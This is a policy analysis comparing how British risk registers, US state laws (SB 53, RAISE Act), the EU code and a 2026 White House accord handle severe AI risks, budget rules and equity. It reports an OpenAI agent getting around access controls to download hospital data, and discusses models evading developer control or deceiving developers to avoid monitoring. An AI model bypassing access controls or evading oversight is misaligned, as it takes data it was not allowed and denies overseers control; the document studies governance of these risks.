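One rule is to fund whatever has the highest return first. If the estimates are right, this puts £60 million into frequent harms and £40 million into rare events, and saves 128 lives, more than any other division would.

But officials know much less about the right-hand column than about the left. If the table is correct, officials who underestimated the rare-event figures tenfold would spend everything on frequent harms, while those who overestimated them tenfold would spend £80 million on rare events. The range in the event tree for loss of control is much wider than tenfold.

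A second rule guarantees at least £20 million for each kind of risk and allocates the rest by return. A third gives rare events a fixed share, here 20 per cent, whatever the estimates are.

| Rule | Estimates correct | Rare events underestimated tenfold | Rare events overestimated tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return first | 128 | 90 | 98 |
| Protected minimum of £20 million each | 128 | 124 | 98 |
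| Fixed 20% for rare events | 124 | 124 | 124 |

The fixed share looks good here because 20 per cent is close to the optimum. If spending on rare events saved ten times as many lives as the table assumes, the best division would save 710 lives and the fixed share 484. A fixed share also stays the same when a danger grows or someone invents a better safeguard, and both are likely with AI. Its one practical advantage is that nobody can get more money by exaggerating a probability.

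Protecting a minimum for both kinds of risk and allocating the rest by return seems the best of the three options. It loses nothing when the estimates are right and prevents the worst result when officials wrongly dismiss rare events. It also partly meets the objection from Gebru and colleagues, since officials with a new fear about extinction could not take the last £20 million from people whom biased systems are hurting. It gives less protection against exaggerated estimates of rare risks, so the minimum for frequent harms may need to be higher than in this example.

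Under a spending minimum, departments can relabel what they already do, for instance by counting a routine software upgrade as preparation for a severe AI event, and they may waste money that they are obliged to spend. In some of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on extinction risk was zero. If officials know of no measure that works, they can use the minimum for research and exercises until they find one.

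All three rules in the example count lives regardless of whose they are. Officials who care about unequal harm could publish, beside each block, how many of the people saved are from disadvantaged groups. This would also show whether a minimum protects mainly well-off people.

### What a framework has to contain

A framework can discuss severe AI events at length without leading to any action, so each item below includes a test that an outsider could apply.

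| What the framework needs | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Severe scenarios with scores | Look for a likelihood and an impact score for loss of control. A mention in the text is not enough. |
| Probability ranges | Rank the risks by their low figures and then by their high ones. Readers should be able to do both. |
| An impact scale without a ceiling | Take any event and imagine one that kills ten times as many people. It should score higher. |
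| Impacts by group | Look for the expected deaths or losses of at least one disadvantaged group beside the national figure. |
| A named owner | Ask who would have to explain to the legislature why preparations were missing. There should be one answer. |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Describe an incident to two officials separately. They should agree on what has to happen next. |
| Funded capacity | Find the budget and the staff, and ask whether they could start work tomorrow. |
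| Exercises that include disadvantaged groups | Check who took part and what officials changed afterwards. |
| Incident reporting | Take a real incident and ask whether the rules would have required a report. |
| Outside audit | Find out who chooses and pays the auditor, and who can stop publication. |
| A short review date | Compare the interval with how quickly companies replace the models that the assessment describes. |

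Several of these measures depend on one another. A trigger such as "two hospitals lose control of an AI agent in the same week" works only if hospitals have to report such incidents, and a named owner can do little without staff.

Exercises can correct officials' mistakes about how people live. Officials rehearsing a three-day payment failure might assume that most households have food and some cash at home. A parent who is paid weekly and shops daily could tell them otherwise. For a power cut exercise, they could invite people who use oxygen machines at home and find out whether anyone knows their addresses.

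How soon a risk should be reviewed depends on how fast it is changing. If the chance of an event doubles every year, its score is too low by a factor of two after one year and a factor of eight after three. A yearly review would keep that error tolerable, as long as a major incident or a much more capable model also triggers an immediate review.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies.

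The definitions of catastrophic risk in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are the same. A risk counts if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

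- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyber attack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

Both states lowered the casualty threshold to 50 people while the bills were under discussion. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's earlier threshold as 100 deaths, and an analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that also used 100 people. Fifty is low for a national emergency, since a "moderate" event in the British register can kill up to 200 people. The laws therefore cover severe AI events, but they do not distinguish between a risk to 51 people and a risk to 5 million.

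The money threshold counts every dollar of loss equally. If an AI agent stole the entire savings of 100,000 poor families, $5,000 each, the $500 million loss would not qualify, but the destruction of one $1.2 billion data centre would. Legislators could fix this with a second test based on the number of people who lose most of what they own.

The phrase "single incident" also excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents. A benefits algorithm that makes 40,000 separate mistakes a year would not count, no matter how long it ran. This exclusion is reasonable in a law about catastrophes, as long as another law deals with the algorithm.

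Companies covered by either law must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year. They also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries help in judging the risk of loss of control, because a company may use its most capable model internally before anyone outside knows about it.

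The short deadlines make the reporting rules look stronger than they are. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, and both allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But loss of control or theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

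Nobody was injured when OpenAI's agent got around access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. On the facts OpenAI published, neither law would probably have required a report. Planners need to hear about near misses like this one. An easy amendment would require companies to report whenever a model accesses somebody else's system without authorisation.

Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. Companies must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but a company could comply by describing very little. The California State Assembly had considered requiring yearly audits, starting in 2030 so that the auditing industry had time to grow. New York also dropped its audit requirement and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California kept its protections for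 whistleblowers.

Fines are small, at up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. For the smallest company subject to all the duties, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. New York does better on funding, because it charges large developers for the cost of the office that administers the law.

### The European code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. According to thezvi's *The Week in AI Governance*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed to signing it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

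The safety chapter comes closer than the American laws to what a risk register needs. Signatories must write scenarios for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must estimate the likelihood and severity of each, though they may use words rather than numbers. They must also define levels of risk in advance, decide which levels are acceptable, and assign responsibility for managing the risks.

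Under the code, companies must report even a single death linked to a model within 10 days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. They have 15 days to report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A report of discrimination by an AI system could therefore, in principle, go to the same office through the same procedure as a report of a blackout. Of these arrangements, the code comes closest to a reporting system for both frequent and rare harms.

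Signatories generally have to let independent outsiders evaluate their models unless, for example, they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They review their frameworks yearly and update reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a short agreement that Trump called "morally binding". Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026) describes it in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as deliberately light-touch. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but told reporters the agreement was only "a start".

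Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the accord. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the work. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. The accord includes no threshold for deaths or damage, and no promise to tell the government or the public about incidents.

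Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed dates for these promises in December.

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

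A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the accord sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The accord also lets companies choose and pay their auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules for auditing, but the question is still a good one. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and the accord does not rule out a similar arrangement.

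### How the arrangements compare

In the table, "yes" means the text includes the item, whether or not anyone carries it out well. The British column covers the national register and the separate analysis of chronic risks.

| Requirement | UK registers | NIST's AI RMF | EU code | California | New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe scenarios with scores | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
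| Probability ranges | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Impact scale without a ceiling | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Impacts by group | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Named owner | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Funded capacity | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Exercises with disadvantaged groups | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
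| Incident reporting | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Outside audit | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Short review date | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

Britain gets "partly" for severe scenarios because its public register scores cyber attacks but not loss of control. It also gets "partly" for exercises because officials used Exercise Pegasus to test a tool for estimating disproportionate harm, which is useful but not the same as inviting the people concerned to take part. Unlike any of the newer American arrangements, NIST's framework includes telling affected communities about incidents, but it is voluntary and its first version is nearly four years old.

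The EU code has the most "yes" marks, but it is not a substitute for a national register because each company estimates the risk from its own models. Only the British system tries to assess harm to a whole country and assign a government department to prepare for it. A government could combine the two by requiring companies to submit their scenarios and estimates as evidence for its own register.

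### Whether any of them asks who is hurt

Britain and NIST consider who bears the harm to a limited extent. British officials collect evidence on vulnerable people but leave it out of the impact score, and NIST mentions that harm can vary between groups but does not connect this to catastrophic risks. The EU code covers individual rights but does not call for companies to estimate how deaths or losses in a disaster would be distributed.

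The California and New York laws and the White House accord do not address who would bear the harm. The word "equitable" appears in California's SB 53 only in a part about a public computing service. Both state laws require developers to list the languages their models support, which could help identify people whom a model serves badly, but does not show who would suffer in a disaster.

There is a case for leaving out the question of who bears the harm. Laws against discrimination already exist, and a narrow safety law is easier to pass and enforce. A company that trains a general model often does not know whether a customer will use it in a rural clinic or an investment bank, so it would have to guess who might be harmed.

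The public bodies that receive companies' reports are better placed to identify who would bear the harm. In California, companies report to the Office of Emergency Services, which plans for fires and earthquakes, and in New York they report to an office in the department that supervises banks and insurers. Either body could take a company's scenario, such as a week without electronic payments, and work out which residents would run out of money first. Neither state's law requires this, but New York's allows the office to make further rules on reporting and publication.

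### Proposals not yet in force

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would go further than the accord. *The Great American AI Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, would weigh a model's catastrophic risks against its expected benefits. The Future of Life Institute had warned NIST against letting benefits offset harms in this way.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three other proposals in December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their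 models harm third parties in unintended ways.

Liability would make companies take into account more of the harm they do to other people, but a firm could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a national disaster. Compulsory insurance or a shared fund could cover more. The fund's rules would also have to set who gets paid first, because a family with no savings cannot wait years for a legal dispute to end.

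On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Negotiators could use the disclosure section to require governments and companies to report which groups and countries an incident harmed most. Many of the poorest countries are not in the G20, so they would need another way to help write those rules.
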